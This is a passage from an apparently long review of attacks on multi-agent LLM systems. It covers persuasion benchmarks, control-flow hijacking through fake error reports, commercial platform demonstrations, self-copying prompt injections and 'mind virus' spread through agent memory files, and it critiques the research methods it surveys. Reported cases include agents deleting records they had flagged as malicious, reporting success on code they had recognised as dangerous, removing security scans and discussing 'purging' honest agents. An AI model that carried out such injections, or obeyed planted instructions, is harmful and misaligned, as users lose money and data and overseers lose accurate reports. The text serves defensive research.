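Here A is 1 if the segment concerns an account and 0 otherwise, and K is 1 if it contains the key and 0 otherwise. The number α is the usual probability that an account request goes to the compromised agent, and ρ is how much the key adds to that probability. With α = 0.5 and ρ = 0.3, the compromised agent receives 50 percent of account requests without the key, 80 percent of those with it, and no flight searches.

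Arif and colleagues tested the attack with neither fragment, only the key, only the template, and both. They ran 50 episodes for each configuration and counted a success when the compromised agent wrote a reserved marker that never appears in normal output. Optimizing the positions of the key and the template made the attack succeed substantially more often, while false activations stayed low. Neither guard models that inspect one message at a time nor tool restrictions reliably stopped the attack.

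The four conditions show that the attack needs both fragments, but not that it needs several agents. The key and the template take effect inside one agent, and a single agent with the altered template would always receive the key because it would receive every segment. Dividing the work among agents makes the attack less reliable, since the segment with the key may go to an agent without the altered template. It also makes the attack harder to notice, because the client never sees the remote agent's template. The simulation makes the attack easier than it would be in practice by letting the attacker set ρ, whereas a real attacker would have to find a phrase that gets the key's segment routed to the compromised agent.

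### Do models trust other agents more than users?

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tried to get 18 models current in mid-2025 to decode and run a malicious program that gives an outsider control of the computer. They delivered the command in three ways: a user typed it, the agent retrieved a document that contained it in hidden text, or an agent without terminal access read such a document and passed the command to a second agent with access.

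In this study, a model counts as vulnerable if it ran the program at least once across six prompts, with up to three runs of each. Of the models tested, 94.4 percent were vulnerable to the typed command, 83.3 percent to the poisoned document and 100 percent to the request from another agent. These percentages don't show how often each model ran the program, but the detailed results allow a finer count by pairs of model and prompt.

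| Delivery | Vulnerable models | Successful pairs, all models | Four most resistant models | Other 14 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed by a user | 17 of 18 | 80 of 108 (74%) | 6 of 24 | 74 of 84 |
| Poisoned document | 15 of 18 | 63 of 108 (58%) | 2 of 24 | 61 of 84 |
| Request from another agent | 18 of 18 | 88 of 108 (81%) | 18 of 24 | 70 of 84 |

The whole increase comes from the four models that complied least with typed commands: Llama 4, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other 14, which ran nearly anything, complied slightly less often when the request came from an agent. So sending a request through another agent mattered mainly for models that had learned to refuse.

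Lupinacci and colleagues attribute the difference to trust between agents alone, but the conditions differ in other ways. The second agent's system prompt states that other agents invoke it to complete specific operations, which encourages it to obey. It also receives the bare command, whereas the command from the user or the document comes with demands to run it immediately without asking for permission. A careful model may refuse because of that wording. Separating the effect of trust from that of wording would require giving the same agent the same bare command from a user, which the study didn't do.

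Passing a task between agents can block an attack as well as deliver it, depending on what the receiving agent's tool can do. In a follow-up with three of the models, Lupinacci and colleagues replaced the terminal with a tool that only checks whether another computer responds, and hid the malicious command after the computer's address. The typed and retrieved versions still worked on all three models, but the request from another agent worked on none, because the receiving agent picked out the address and ignored the rest. When the tool was a file-search program with a built-in option to run commands, the request from another agent worked on all three again.

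### Fourteen routes into a six-agent system

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, a paper from an ICML 2026 workshop, Paul and Nandy list 14 routes for prompt injection and test each on a six-agent system that analyzes financial documents. The agents are an orchestrator and five specialists for retrieval, code, analysis, compliance and output. The attacker controls content that the agents read, but none of the agents themselves, and succeeds when an agent acts outside its permitted scope.

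| Category | Routes and success rates | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| User input | Overriding instructions (22%), imitating a system message (18%), changing the task midway (16%) | 19% |
| Tool outputs | Poisoned documents (48%), replies from outside services (44%), altered data formats (38%), tool descriptions (42%) | 43% |
| Messages between agents | Instructions inside a reply (36%), long replies that crowd out the receiver's system prompt (28%), replies that look like system messages (34%), requests outside the normal chain of delegation (26%) | 31% |
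| Orchestrator's coordination | Sending tasks to the wrong agent (32%), corrupting the merged result (28%), preventing the workflow from stopping (24%) | 28% |

The seven routes through user input and tool outputs also exist for a single agent with tools. The seven that need other agents were no easier to exploit, with an average success rate of 30 percent compared with about 33 percent for the first group. Paul and Nandy argue that a successful attack on the orchestrator's coordination does the most harm, because it turns a local compromise into a failure of the whole system, but they report no measure of harm.

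Each rate comes from 50 prompts and is the highest among three models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, so it overstates the risk for a typical one of them. All three are now old. The paper's headline figure, that 67 percent of agents are vulnerable, means four out of six. Paul and Nandy also did not run the attacks on an agent working alone. They cite an earlier benchmark in which injected instructions worked 24 percent of the time on GPT-4, but it used different tasks and prompts, so the gap between 24 and 43 percent can't be attributed to the number of agents.

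They then added four defenses: signed messages with a record of their origin, filters at every agent's boundary, tool permissions that the infrastructure enforces, and a monitor for unusual communication. The paper reports that together these reduced the overall attack success rate from 31.2 to 4.2 percent, although its figures for the four categories average about 3.2 percent. Signing and origin records cut successful injection between agents from 31 to 2.8 percent, which is puzzling because an agent that has obeyed an injected instruction can still sign its messages. The effect of the permissions is easier to understand, since they block a forbidden tool call whatever the agent has read.

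### Is a multi-agent system just one large model?

A skeptic could treat the assistant's five agents as a single model that takes in text, some of it corrupted, and outputs actions. On this view, research on prompt injection already covers the case where an attacker controls some of the agents.

This is a reasonable starting assumption when the attacker stays outside the box, and anyone who claims that the agents inside make a difference should have to show it. It still holds fairly well for a corrupted Browser, which can only send text to Planner and so resembles a malicious search tool attached to a single agent. It fails for a corrupted Bank, which can make the payment itself without any corrupted input to the box.

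Treating the system as a single box also hides the places where a designer can intervene. Separate agents can have different permissions, unlike one agent with every tool, and a restriction on Bank still works when Browser is corrupted. A single box also has no votes or delegated authority to protect.

Few experiments have tested whether interaction between agents makes a given attack worse. Yang and colleagues examined 44 works that evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. Of these, 21 study failures that could be inherited from a single agent or amplified by interaction, but only six compare the results with those for a single agent, which is the natural baseline. The other 15 show that an attack succeeds against the multi-agent systems they tested, though the same attack might succeed as often, or more often, against one agent.

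Six comparisons, with different attacks and systems, can't establish that multi-agent systems are generally easier to attack, or by how much. A developer choosing between one agent and five therefore has little evidence on which is safer, and high attack success rates against multi-agent systems don't show that a single agent is safer.

The gap is similar for failures with no single-agent counterpart. Of 36 works that study them, some of which are also among the 21, only 12 varied the relation between agents that might cause the failure, for example by removing links. The other 24 may document real failures, but they don't show which relation caused them, so a designer can't tell from them which link or permission to change.

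## How can one corrupted agent make honest agents do harm?

A corrupted Browser cannot move money itself, so to steal from the user it has to get Planner to tell Bank to pay. If the user has already asked for a payment, as with the electrician's invoice, Browser only has to report a false account number. Causing a payment that nobody requested is harder. Suppose the user only wants to know when the electrician can come. Browser then has to make a payment look like a step toward the answer, for example by reporting that the electrician confirms dates only after a deposit. Planner's job includes handling such obstacles, so it may well tell Bank to pay.

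### What each handoff leaves out

| Message | What it contains | What the receiver cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Browser to Planner | A claim that the electrician wants a deposit, with an amount and an account number | Whether the web page mentions a deposit |
| Planner to Bank | An order to pay that amount into that account | That the deposit was Browser's claim, and that the user asked only about dates |
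| Bank to the bank's server | The transfer and valid credentials | That any other agent took part |

Planner can trace the claim to Browser, but it turns the claim into its own order when it writes to Bank. Bank can check that order only against Bank's instructions. In the version Nöther and colleagues simulated, those instructions are to perform the transactions that Planner gives Bank. The bank's server then receives an ordinary transfer from an authorized client.

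Yang and colleagues see this loss of origin, purpose or scope as the recurring failure in attacks on delegated authority. They note that even a translation or summary along the way can cause it.

In a published run from the simulated software company, the attacker controlled the code reviewer and wanted the programmer to add a certain software library. The reviewer recommended a library for tracking error tickets in the middle of sensible advice about tests and naming. The CEO agent copied the recommendation into its own task list, so the request reached the programmer as an order from the CEO, and the programmer imported a ticketing library.

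In 1988, Norm Hardy described a simpler form of this problem, the "confused deputy". His deputy was a compiler, a program that translates source code, and it had permission to write to a directory that held billing records. A user without that permission named the billing file as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrote the records. Bank is likewise a deputy, because it spends the user's money at the request of agents that have no right to spend it. But Hardy's compiler carried out every well-formed request, whereas a language model may refuse one that looks wrong. A corrupted Browser therefore has to persuade Bank, and it can often try again if it fails.

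### How much do repeated attempts help?

Suppose Planner and Bank each accept a harmful request half the time, independently of each other. One attempt then succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The probability that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.25)^10 = 1 − 0.75^10 ≈ 0.94

A third honest agent with the same odds would cut the success rate of a single attempt to 12.5 percent, but ten attempts would still succeed 74 percent of the time. If the first refusal ended the run, however, the attacker's success rate with two honest agents would stay at 25 percent.

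Real attempts are not independent, which can help either the attacker or the defender. A model that refuses a request once will tend to refuse it again. In the extreme case, a quarter of requests always succeed and the rest always fail, so repeating a request ten times works no more often than sending it once. The first refusal also stays in Planner's context and may make Planner more likely to reject what Browser sends next. But Browser can use a refusal to come up with a better reason.

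If Planner and Bank shared a model and always agreed, a single attempt would succeed half the time instead of a quarter of the time. Planner also partly controls the number of attempts, because Browser can write only when Planner gives it a task. The 94 percent figure illustrates how fast small chances add up and is not a forecast for a real system.

### Measuring persuasion with BAD-ACTS

The best evidence on persuasion comes from BAD-ACTS, the benchmark that Nöther and colleagues built on their five simulated systems. It centers on 238 harmful actions, such as buying a 3D printer without the user's permission, planting a ransom note on the user's device or adding a dangerous sport to a travel plan. The researchers asked Llama-3 and GPT-4 for actions until each model had failed 30 times in a row to suggest a new one, and they checked and edited each action by hand. Another 699 actions, which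 they curated but did not edit, are for training attackers and defenses.

In each run, one agent receives instructions to keep playing its role while getting the others to perform one of the harmful actions, without raising suspicion. The run ends when the orchestrator closes the task or after 50 turns, so the corrupted agent often has time for several attempts. A rule then searches the tool calls for keywords that mark the harmful action. On 100 randomly chosen runs, the rule's results matched human judgments 98 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for a language model acting as judge.

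The researchers corrupted each agent in turn, but left out cases in which that agent could perform the harmful action itself. For example, they didn't count payments when the corrupted agent was the Bank. The results therefore measure how well a corrupted agent can persuade the others. They understate the danger from an attacker who can choose any agent, because that attacker would choose one with the tool needed for the action.

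The table gives success rates in percent. In the last two columns, the attacker controls no agent but either appends a command to the user's request or plants one in a tool's output.

| Model | At least one choice of corrupted agent works | Average over all choices | Appended command | Corrupted tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70b | 82 | 52 | 64 | 31 |
| GPT-4.1 | 76 | 53 | not tested | not tested |
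| Qwen2.5 | 71 | 41 | 60 | 59 |
| Llama-8b | 68 | 39 | 52 | 28 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62 | 40 | not tested | not tested |
| Mistral-Nemo | 59 | 33 | 58 | 38 |
| Command-R | 49 | 31 | 36 | 14 |
| Qwen3 | 40 | 28 | 41 | 38 |

Success rates vary widely between systems. Qwen3 has the lowest overall rate, but with it a corrupted agent succeeded 95 percent of the time in travel planning, more often than with any other model, and 13 percent of the time in the debate. For unauthorized purchases and transfers, the category closest to the electrician's payment, the success rate was 87 percent with Llama-70b, 78 percent with Qwen3 and 29 percent with Mistral-Nemo.

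Nöther and colleagues argue that models are better at resisting harms familiar from chatbots, such as offensive text, than harms that only agents can do, such as deleting files. If so, safety training for chatbots doesn't carry over to agents. But the pattern has exceptions. With Llama-70b, the attack produced copyright violations 96 percent of the time and file deletions 76 percent.

#### What the first column counts

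The first column, the paper's headline result, counts an attack as successful if it works with at least one choice of corrupted agent. Each system has five to seven agents, so for most actions the attacker gets several tries, whereas the appended command gets one.

Extra tries raise the success rate even if the attacker doesn't know which agent to pick. In the personal assistant with Llama-70b, the average corrupted agent succeeded 30 percent of the time. Four independent tries at 30 percent would produce at least one success 76 percent of the time, which is close to the reported rate of 70 percent. An attacker who must choose one agent in advance should expect a success rate between the average and the reported rate, depending on how well they choose.

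The researchers conclude that corrupted agents manipulate much more effectively than a fixed command does. The headline rate supports this on most models, but the average corrupted agent did worse than the appended command on all six models tested both ways, and worse than the corrupted tool on three.

GPT-4.1's overall average of 53 percent is higher than its average in any of the five systems, so it is either wrong or not a plain mean of the five. Plain means would be 42 percent for both GPT-4.1 and Llama-70b, and 22 percent for Qwen3, which would make the average corrupted agent look even weaker. The corrupted-tool figures leave out the debate, which has no tools. Without the debate, Qwen3's headline rate rises from 40 to 47 percent, so its near tie with the corrupted tool's 38 percent is partly due to comparing different sets of systems.

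BAD-ACTS shows that an ordinary model given a hostile prompt can often persuade other agents to take harmful actions, but not that taking over an agent works better than simpler attacks.

### Sabotage and collusion in TAMAS

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a second benchmark, covers more kinds of attack but provides less evidence about persuasion. It has 300 adversarial tasks for teams of four agents in education, law, finance, healthcare and news, with ten tasks per field for each of six attacks. One attack appends a malicious instruction to the user's request, and another pretends that the request comes from someone in authority. A third plants instructions in what the agents read. In the other three, the attacker rewrites the system prompts of one or more agents.

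These averages, in percent, cover ten models on AutoGen, a framework from Microsoft, with three ways of deciding which agent acts next.

| Attack | Orchestrator decides | Fixed order | Agents hand over to each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appended instruction | 82 | 79 | 68 |
| False authority | 78 | 80 | 82 |
| Planted instruction | 27 | 56 | 52 |
| One "Byzantine" agent | 44 | 47 | 47 |
| Colluding agents | 4 | 13 | 3 |
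| Contradicting agents | 10 | 23 | 14 |

Kavathekar and colleagues use "Byzantine" more narrowly than usual, to mean an agent that gives wrong or nonsensical output or sabotages its own tools. Such an agent can succeed without convincing any other agent, so its success rate is weak evidence of whether honest agents would follow it.

The low success rates for colluding agents are surprising, since two corrupted agents should be able to do whatever one can. The scoring is part of the explanation, because in several runs the benchmark counted the attack as a failure when one colluding agent completed the malicious task and the other did not. The paper's text gives a range of 2 to 16 percent for collusion, but its detailed results range from 0 to 34 percent.

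Almost none of the harmful tasks failed because agents refused them. In teams with an orchestrator, the judge classified 88 to 98 percent of the collusion runs as failed attempts at the harmful task. Honest agents rarely objected, and sometimes they went ahead even after recognizing the danger. In one run, an agent flagged a request to delete all quiz records as potentially malicious and then deleted them. A more competent team might have finished more of these tasks.

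### Hijacking the flow of control

A corrupted agent can also change which agent acts next. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov call this control-flow hijacking in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025). They distinguish data (the content agents produce) from metadata (the status reports and error messages an orchestrator uses to plan the next step). A false price in a summary corrupts the data, but a false error message corrupts the metadata and can make the orchestrator send the whole task to a different agent.

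The attack proceeds as follows:

1. The user asks the system to open a file or web page that the attacker has written.
2. The orchestrator gives the job to an agent that can read it.
3. The content imitates an error report, according to which another agent has to run the file before anyone can see it.
4. The reading agent passes this on, and the orchestrator takes it for a genuine status report and changes its plan.
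5. The agent that runs code executes the attacker's program.

The attacker here controls only the content, and every agent starts out honest. A corrupted reading agent could send the same false report without reading a malicious file.

Orchestrators are vulnerable to false error reports because they are meant to adapt when something fails. A system that gave up at the first error would be much less useful, and from inside the system a false error looks like a real one.

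Triedman and colleagues tested the attack on three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Gemini 1.5. The harmful program would have given an outsider control of the user's computer. They ran 60 trials for each pairing of orchestrator and model. When the attack arrived through a web page that redirected the system to a second file, the average success rate ranged from 45 to 64 percent across five orchestrators. Simple averages of the rates for each model are higher, between 49 and 77 percent.

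Success rates depended heavily on the attack route. In AutoGen, success fell to around 20 percent when one page contained both the false error and the program. In MetaGPT, attacks through a file already on the user's computer succeeded 3 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the redirect. With CrewAI, the researchers also got systems to collect personal data and send it to the attacker, with success rates of 3 to 65 percent.

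The contrast between direct requests and the redirect attack was starkest for GPT-4o. When a user asked for the malicious program directly, GPT-4o systems refused 72 percent of the time and never ran it. Under the redirect attack, they ran it in 58 to 90 percent of trials, depending on the orchestrator. Lupinacci and colleagues found a similar effect when another agent made the request, mainly in models that usually refused users.

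Some of this gap surely arises because the direct request was openly malicious and the false error was not. Three older prompt-injection templates succeeded at most 1 percent of the time on the same systems. Triedman and colleagues take this as a sign that control-flow hijacking is a new kind of attack, but the older templates may also have been poor. Nobody can say how much the division of labor between agents contributed without testing the same web pages on one agent that can both read files and run code.

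#### When an agent refuses and the system carries on

In several recorded runs, an agent's refusal or warning did not stop the system from proceeding. In one, the coding agent refused to write the malicious program, but the file-reading agent then wrote its own version, with a comment warning that it was dangerous, and a third agent ran it. In others, the coding agent recognized the program as malicious and put warnings in the code, but reported success to the orchestrator, which told it to go ahead.

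In both cases an agent had noticed the danger, but the warning never reached the part of the system that made the decision. The paper doesn't report how often this happens, but the two cases show that an agent's refusal protects the system only if the orchestrator treats it as a reason to stop.

### Demonstrations on commercial platforms

Security companies have since reproduced such attacks on products that businesses use. For *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS*, Trail of Bits built a small system with Google's Agent Development Kit, in which an orchestrator directs one agent that browses the web and another that runs code. A malicious web page got the browsing agent to pass the attacker's code to the other agent, which ran it.

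They also added a model that checks everything arriving from the web. The attack still worked when they put the instruction in the web address the user pasted in, because the model didn't check user input. Trail of Bits describes hijacking as a variant of prompt injection and as the confused deputy problem at scale. It attributes the weakness to powerful agents acting on unchecked output from less powerful ones.

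*When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, by the security company Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, describes a comparable attack that an ordinary chatbot user could carry out. The researchers tested a demonstration app for managing home energy use, running on Amazon's Bedrock service. They first got the supervisor agent to reveal roughly what the other agents did, then had it forward a message, word for word, to the agent for solar panels. That agent filed a support ticket requesting a refund and free credits that the customer was not due.

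Unit 42 ran the tests with Bedrock's protections switched off and found no flaw in Bedrock itself. Amazon's built-in filter for prompt attacks stopped all the attacks once the researchers turned it on. Developers who leave the filter off risk such attacks, but the tests don't show that it would stop a corrupted agent inside the system.

The case closest to a real deployment involves ServiceNow, whose software many companies use to manage internal requests. Agents on its platform can discover one another and pass on work. According to the security company AppOmni, a harmless-looking agent could recruit more powerful agents to change records and email their contents to outsiders, even with the platform's protection against prompt injection switched on. AppOmni's researcher, Aaron Costello, called this "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options" and not a bug in the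 AI (The Hacker News, 2025).

If that is right, better models alone won't solve the problem, and administrators have to decide which agents may recruit which others. AppOmni sells a product that monitors such agents, so it benefits if the danger looks serious. None of the three companies reports how often its attacks fail. Their work proves that hijacking is possible on commercial platforms, but the academic experiments are better evidence of how often it succeeds.

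### Are more capable models easier to manipulate?

In BAD-ACTS, larger models were often more vulnerable than smaller ones from the same company. The attack success rate was 68 percent for Llama-8b and 82 percent for Llama-70b, and it was 62 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 76 percent for GPT-4.1. Nöther and colleagues also had a language model rate the quality of each system's normal work, and found that models that did better work were generally easier to attack.

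This doesn't mean that more capable models are more gullible, because the corrupted agent runs on the same model as its targets. A stronger model is also better at manipulating other agents and at finishing the group's task, harmful or not. To separate these effects, an experimenter would have to keep the attacker's model fixed and change only the honest agents' models.

Triedman and colleagues come close to doing this, because their malicious files stay the same whichever model reads them. In the data-theft tests on CrewAI, a GPT-4o orchestrator was easier to exploit than a GPT-4o-mini orchestrator in all four comparisons. When the other agents ran on GPT-4o-mini and the attack came from a local file, the attack succeeded in 42 percent of trials with the GPT-4o-mini orchestrator and 65 percent with the GPT-4o one. The researchers suggest that a better orchestrator carries out a long attack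 more reliably. But in the redirect attack on AutoGen, GPT-4o-mini ran the malicious program in 88 to 100 percent of trials, compared with 58 to 73 percent for GPT-4o. Capability seems to help the attacker when the attack has many steps, but sometimes to help the defender when the system has a chance to notice that something is wrong.

Qwen3 is the main exception in BAD-ACTS. It is the only model the researchers describe as trained for extended reasoning, and they suggest that reasoning protects against manipulation. They base this mostly on Qwen3's 13 percent rate in the debate. One model is weak evidence for this, especially since Qwen3 did worse than all the others in travel planning.

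BAD-ACTS, TAMAS and the hijacking experiments all used models from 2023 to 2025, so their attack success rates are a poor guide to the models that companies deploy in late 2026. Newer models may be better at spotting suspicious requests, which would lower the rates. But they also complete much longer tasks, which could raise the rates, since many attacks in TAMAS failed only because the agents couldn't finish them.

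## How does corruption spread and persist?

A false payment order does its harm once, but if the text that Browser passes on also includes an instruction to repeat it, every agent that obeys passes it to others. An attacker who took over one agent may then direct several, which is more than the designer of a defense with a corruption budget of ε = 1 planned for.

### How an instruction copies itself

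A self-copying instruction has two parts. The first is a request for whatever the attacker wants, such as a payment. The second is a request to repeat the whole text where another agent will read it. If the electrician's page contains such a text in hidden letters, Browser reads it, obeys, and pastes it into its report to Planner. Planner also obeys and has Notes save the text with the invoice details. The next agent that looks up those details will read the text too.

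A malicious message stops spreading if an agent refuses to copy it. It also stops if an agent summarizes it, because the summary usually leaves out the request to copy. The attacker therefore needs to make word-for-word copying look like part of the agent's ordinary work.

In 2026, OpenAI found that a model can come up with such reasons by itself. OpenAI trained the model, GPT-Red, to attack other models so that the company can correct their weaknesses. According to OpenAI, GPT-Red sends a prompt, observes how the target responds and tries again. In June, during training against such attacks, the company added the goal of making the target repeat the injection on a public output channel, according to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026). OpenAI disclosed the results on September 25.

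In the simplest example, a user asks an agent to answer an email from a personal trainer's office and book a session. The email contains hidden instructions to reply only in Spanish and to quote the entire message at the end, supposedly so that a scheduling system can index it. The agent does both, so its reply also contains the hidden instructions. Replying in Spanish is harmless, but an attacker could substitute a harmful instruction.

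Other examples did more damage. An agent assigned to build a spreadsheet read a false system warning in a dataset, which led it to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. A note that imitated a summary of an agent's earlier work got the agent to remove a security scan from a build script. In Slack, a series of messages, each pointing to the next, led an agent away from its task until it reposted the injection. Antipov (2026) reports in *Prompt injection научилась размножаться через письма, файлы и комментарии к коду* that the email and file attacks worked on research versions of GPT-5.4-mini, and the Slack attack on GPT-5.5.

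All of this happened in simulations. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, notes that the examples show one agent copying the injection, not a chain of agents. They show that a fairly recent model will copy it, but not how often or whether a second agent would obey the copy. OpenAI has since made self-copying one of GPT-Red's goals, so its future models will face such attacks during training.

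### When does an infection grow?

A self-copying instruction can still die out, because some agents ignore it and others lose it when their context or memory fills up. *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes this with an equation like those epidemiologists use for infectious diseases.

In their model, N agents form random pairs in every round. One agent in each pair asks a question and the other answers. A carrier is an agent whose memory holds the instruction, and c is the share of agents that are carriers. The model has two rates:

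- The transmission rate β is the probability that a carrier that asks a question infects an answerer that is not yet a carrier. Answerers can't infect questioners.
- The recovery rate γ is the probability that a carrier loses the instruction during a round. It can catch it again later.

In a random pair, the questioner is a carrier and the answerer is not with probability c(1 − c). There are N/2 pairs, so a round produces (N/2) × βc(1 − c) new carriers on average. As a share of all N agents, that is βc(1 − c)/2. Meanwhile, a share γc recovers. For a large population, the share of carriers therefore changes at the rate

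dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

While carriers are rare, 1 − c is close to 1, and the right-hand side is roughly (β/2 − γ)c. The infection grows if β is greater than 2γ, and otherwise it dies out. Above the threshold, it levels off when new infections balance recoveries, so that β(1 − c)/2 = γ. The long-run share of carriers is then

c = 1 − 2γ/β

The threshold has a factor of 2 because only the agent asking a question can infect its partner. A carrier keeps the instruction for 1/γ rounds on average, asks a question in half of them, and infects its partner with probability β each time. Early on, each carrier therefore infects about β/(2γ) others before it recovers, and the infection grows if that number is above 1. If answerers could also infect questioners, β would only have to exceed γ.

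The table works through two invented cases, each with 1,000 agents and ten carriers at the start.

| | Above the threshold | Below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission rate β | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Recovery rate γ | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| New carriers in the first round | About 4 | About 1.5 |
| Recoveries in the first round | 1 | 2 |
| Share of carriers in the long run | 75 percent | 0 |

In the first case, half the agents are carriers after about 17 rounds. If the same ten carriers start among a million agents, reaching half takes about 40 rounds, so a population a thousand times larger delays the attacker by only about 23 rounds. In the second case, the number of carriers halves about every 14 rounds.

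The threshold means defenders don't have to stop every transmission, as long as they keep β at or below 2γ. Gu and colleagues left open how to build a practical defense that achieves this.

The equation also assumes that any agent can meet any other, which a real system's communication graph usually doesn't allow. It also fits small teams poorly because chance has a large effect in them. A lone carrier among five agents may recover before it infects anyone, even when β is well above the threshold.

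### The first experiments

Gu and colleagues tested the model on agents that ran on LLaVA-1.5, a small open model that reads text and images. Each agent kept an album of recent images, usually ten. To ask another agent a question, it picked the image in its album that best matched what it planned to talk about and sent it with the question. The software then saved the image in the other agent's album, so images could spread without any agent being persuaded to forward them.

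The researchers altered one image, too slightly for a person to notice, so that agents would pick it from their albums regardless of what they planned to discuss. The image also made both the questioner and the answerer produce a harmful sentence that the researchers had chosen. The researchers put the image in the album of one agent out of 256. By round 16, 81 to 91 percent of the agents were producing the sentence, depending on the type of alteration and how varied the conversations were. By round 24, about 98 percent or more were. Jailbreaking one agent per round would have reached at most an eighth of the agents in 32 rounds.

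Agents recover faster when their albums are shorter, because new images soon push the altered one out. In round 16, 44 to 56 percent of agents with two-image albums were producing the sentence, compared with 78 to 90 percent of agents with ten-image albums in the same kind of conversation.

The paper is best known for its simulation of a million agents, nearly all of which produced the harmful sentence before round 32. The caption of its opening figure describes an attack on a single agent, but nobody ran that experiment. The simulation started with 1,024 carriers to save computing time. According to the paper's own equation, if transmission is certain and no agent recovers, starting with one carrier would have added about 14 rounds, which hardly weakens the result.

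Agents can also carry the image without doing harm, so an attacker may reach many agents but control few of them. In several failed attempts with smaller alterations, the image kept spreading while fewer and fewer agents produced the exact sentence.

When Gu and colleagues tried plain text instead of an altered image, they infected no agents. Later in 2024, Lee and Tiwari showed in *Prompt Infection* that written instructions could copy themselves from agent to agent when the agents ran on stronger models such as GPT-4o. Both papers are now mainly of historical interest because developers have replaced the models they tested.

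### Can agents persuade each other to spread an idea?

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah et al., 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence. The researchers, from Anthropic and its fellowship program, studied whether an instruction can spread through ordinary messages by convincing each agent to adopt it and pass it on. They call such an instruction a mind virus. To find effective ones, they had Kimi K2.5 rewrite a pool of candidate texts over many generations and kept those that spread best. They used Kimi, an open model, because Claude models refused to write such texts.

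#### A team of programmers

In the first set of experiments, six agents worked on a shared coding project for 30 turns each. The researchers gave one of them a system prompt with a belief to spread and no tool except direct messages. The beliefs ranged from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI over humans. At the end, the researchers told every agent that its context was about to be erased and gave it one turn to write in its memory file. A language model then graded each file from 0 to 3, and an agent counted as infected only if its file scored a 3, which meant that it clearly advocated the belief.

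The whale belief spread readily among agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the agents began writing software to translate whale calls. The belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Beliefs spread much less when they had to pass through one intermediate agent to reach the rest of the team.

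Serious harm was rarer than infection. In one of 20 trials of the AI supremacy belief on Gemini 3 Flash, the agents went as far as sending a command to the cloud service that hosted them. Much more often, they wrote scripts to keep the belief in place. They also commonly discussed converting, isolating or "purging" agents that had not adopted it, sometimes in conversations between two agents that had both started out uncorrupted. If agents acted on such plans, the remaining honest ones could lose their influence on the group's work without being corrupted themselves.

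#### A chain of strangers

The second set of experiments models a large network whose agents meet briefly. Two agents exchange messages, the program erases their contexts, and a newly infected agent meets a new partner. Only files carry over between meetings. One of them, SOUL.md, holds the agent's current identity and goals, and the program inserts it into the system prompt at the start of every session. This design comes from OpenClaw, a popular program for running autonomous agents.

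One instruction told the agent to create a text file advertising a cryptocurrency, another to secretly mark the code files it saved, a third to delete files from the user's home directory, and a fourth to download and run an installation script from an unknown source. All four spread steadily over many meetings on both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. A fifth, meant to steal secret credentials, never worked on Claude Haiku 4.5.

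The texts persuaded agents by making the action seem useful. For instance, the text that led agents to delete files described those files as clutter from a previous user of a shared machine. In one recorded exchange about the cryptocurrency file, the infected agent openly told a newcomer that it kept finding the file after its memory had been erased, and offered to explain. The newcomer said it would refuse anything deceptive, but it responded favorably to the idea of a tradition that outlasts memory loss and wrote the full text into its own SOUL.md.

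Beliefs were harder to spread intact than actions, because agents retold them in their own words. After several meetings, a text about American dominance had become a remark that agents depend on Linux. It still spread just as well, but it no longer served its author's purpose. The texts that kept their meaning usually included an instruction to copy them word for word.

Resistance varied by model, and general ability did not predict it well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when the researchers put the instruction in its own SOUL.md, it deleted the text and warned its partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also very resistant, but less so when its SOUL.md was blank. GPT-5.4, which had rejected AI supremacy in the coding team, was infected by the action instructions about as often as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

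Agents with coding tasks spread the instructions less, mostly because they focused on the work and neglected to pass anything on. Agents that believed they were on a social network trusted messages less.

#### The effect of a warning

The most effective protection was a paragraph in SOUL.md that warned the agent of "mind viruses, patterns of thought that attempt to spread themselves." It made agents almost completely immune, and it still worked when the researchers evolved new texts to overcome it. Some warned agents persuaded infected partners to remove the viral instruction.

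The warning paragraph is free to add and stopped nearly every infection, but the attackers in these experiments were fairly weak. A single language model wrote nearly all the texts, and Papadopoulos and colleagues did not combine them with known jailbreaks. They call for stronger tests of the warning. A filter for suspicious vocabulary would probably stop fewer infections. Many of the texts talk about protocols, resonance and the continuity of consciousness, but the researchers also evolved versions without these themes that spread well.

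#### Has it happened outside the laboratory?

On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts to spread such instructions, none very successful. Their own attempts in a local copy of the site also failed, because unrelated posts diluted the message and each repost weakened it. They achieved moderate spread on Gemini 3 Flash only with an installation script that overwrote SOUL.md directly, so they no longer had to persuade the agent to save the text.

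Mind viruses, which copy themselves from agent to agent, seem to be a real but limited threat for now. In many current teams, all agents work on the same machine, so an attacker who has corrupted one agent already has access to that machine and has little reason to infect the others. Spreading a virus becomes worthwhile when the agent with the privileged tool is several handoffs away from anything the attacker can reach. Companies that give specialized agents separate permissions are building such systems.

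In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found that agents had influenced one another at scale without an outside attacker.

### Where copies survive

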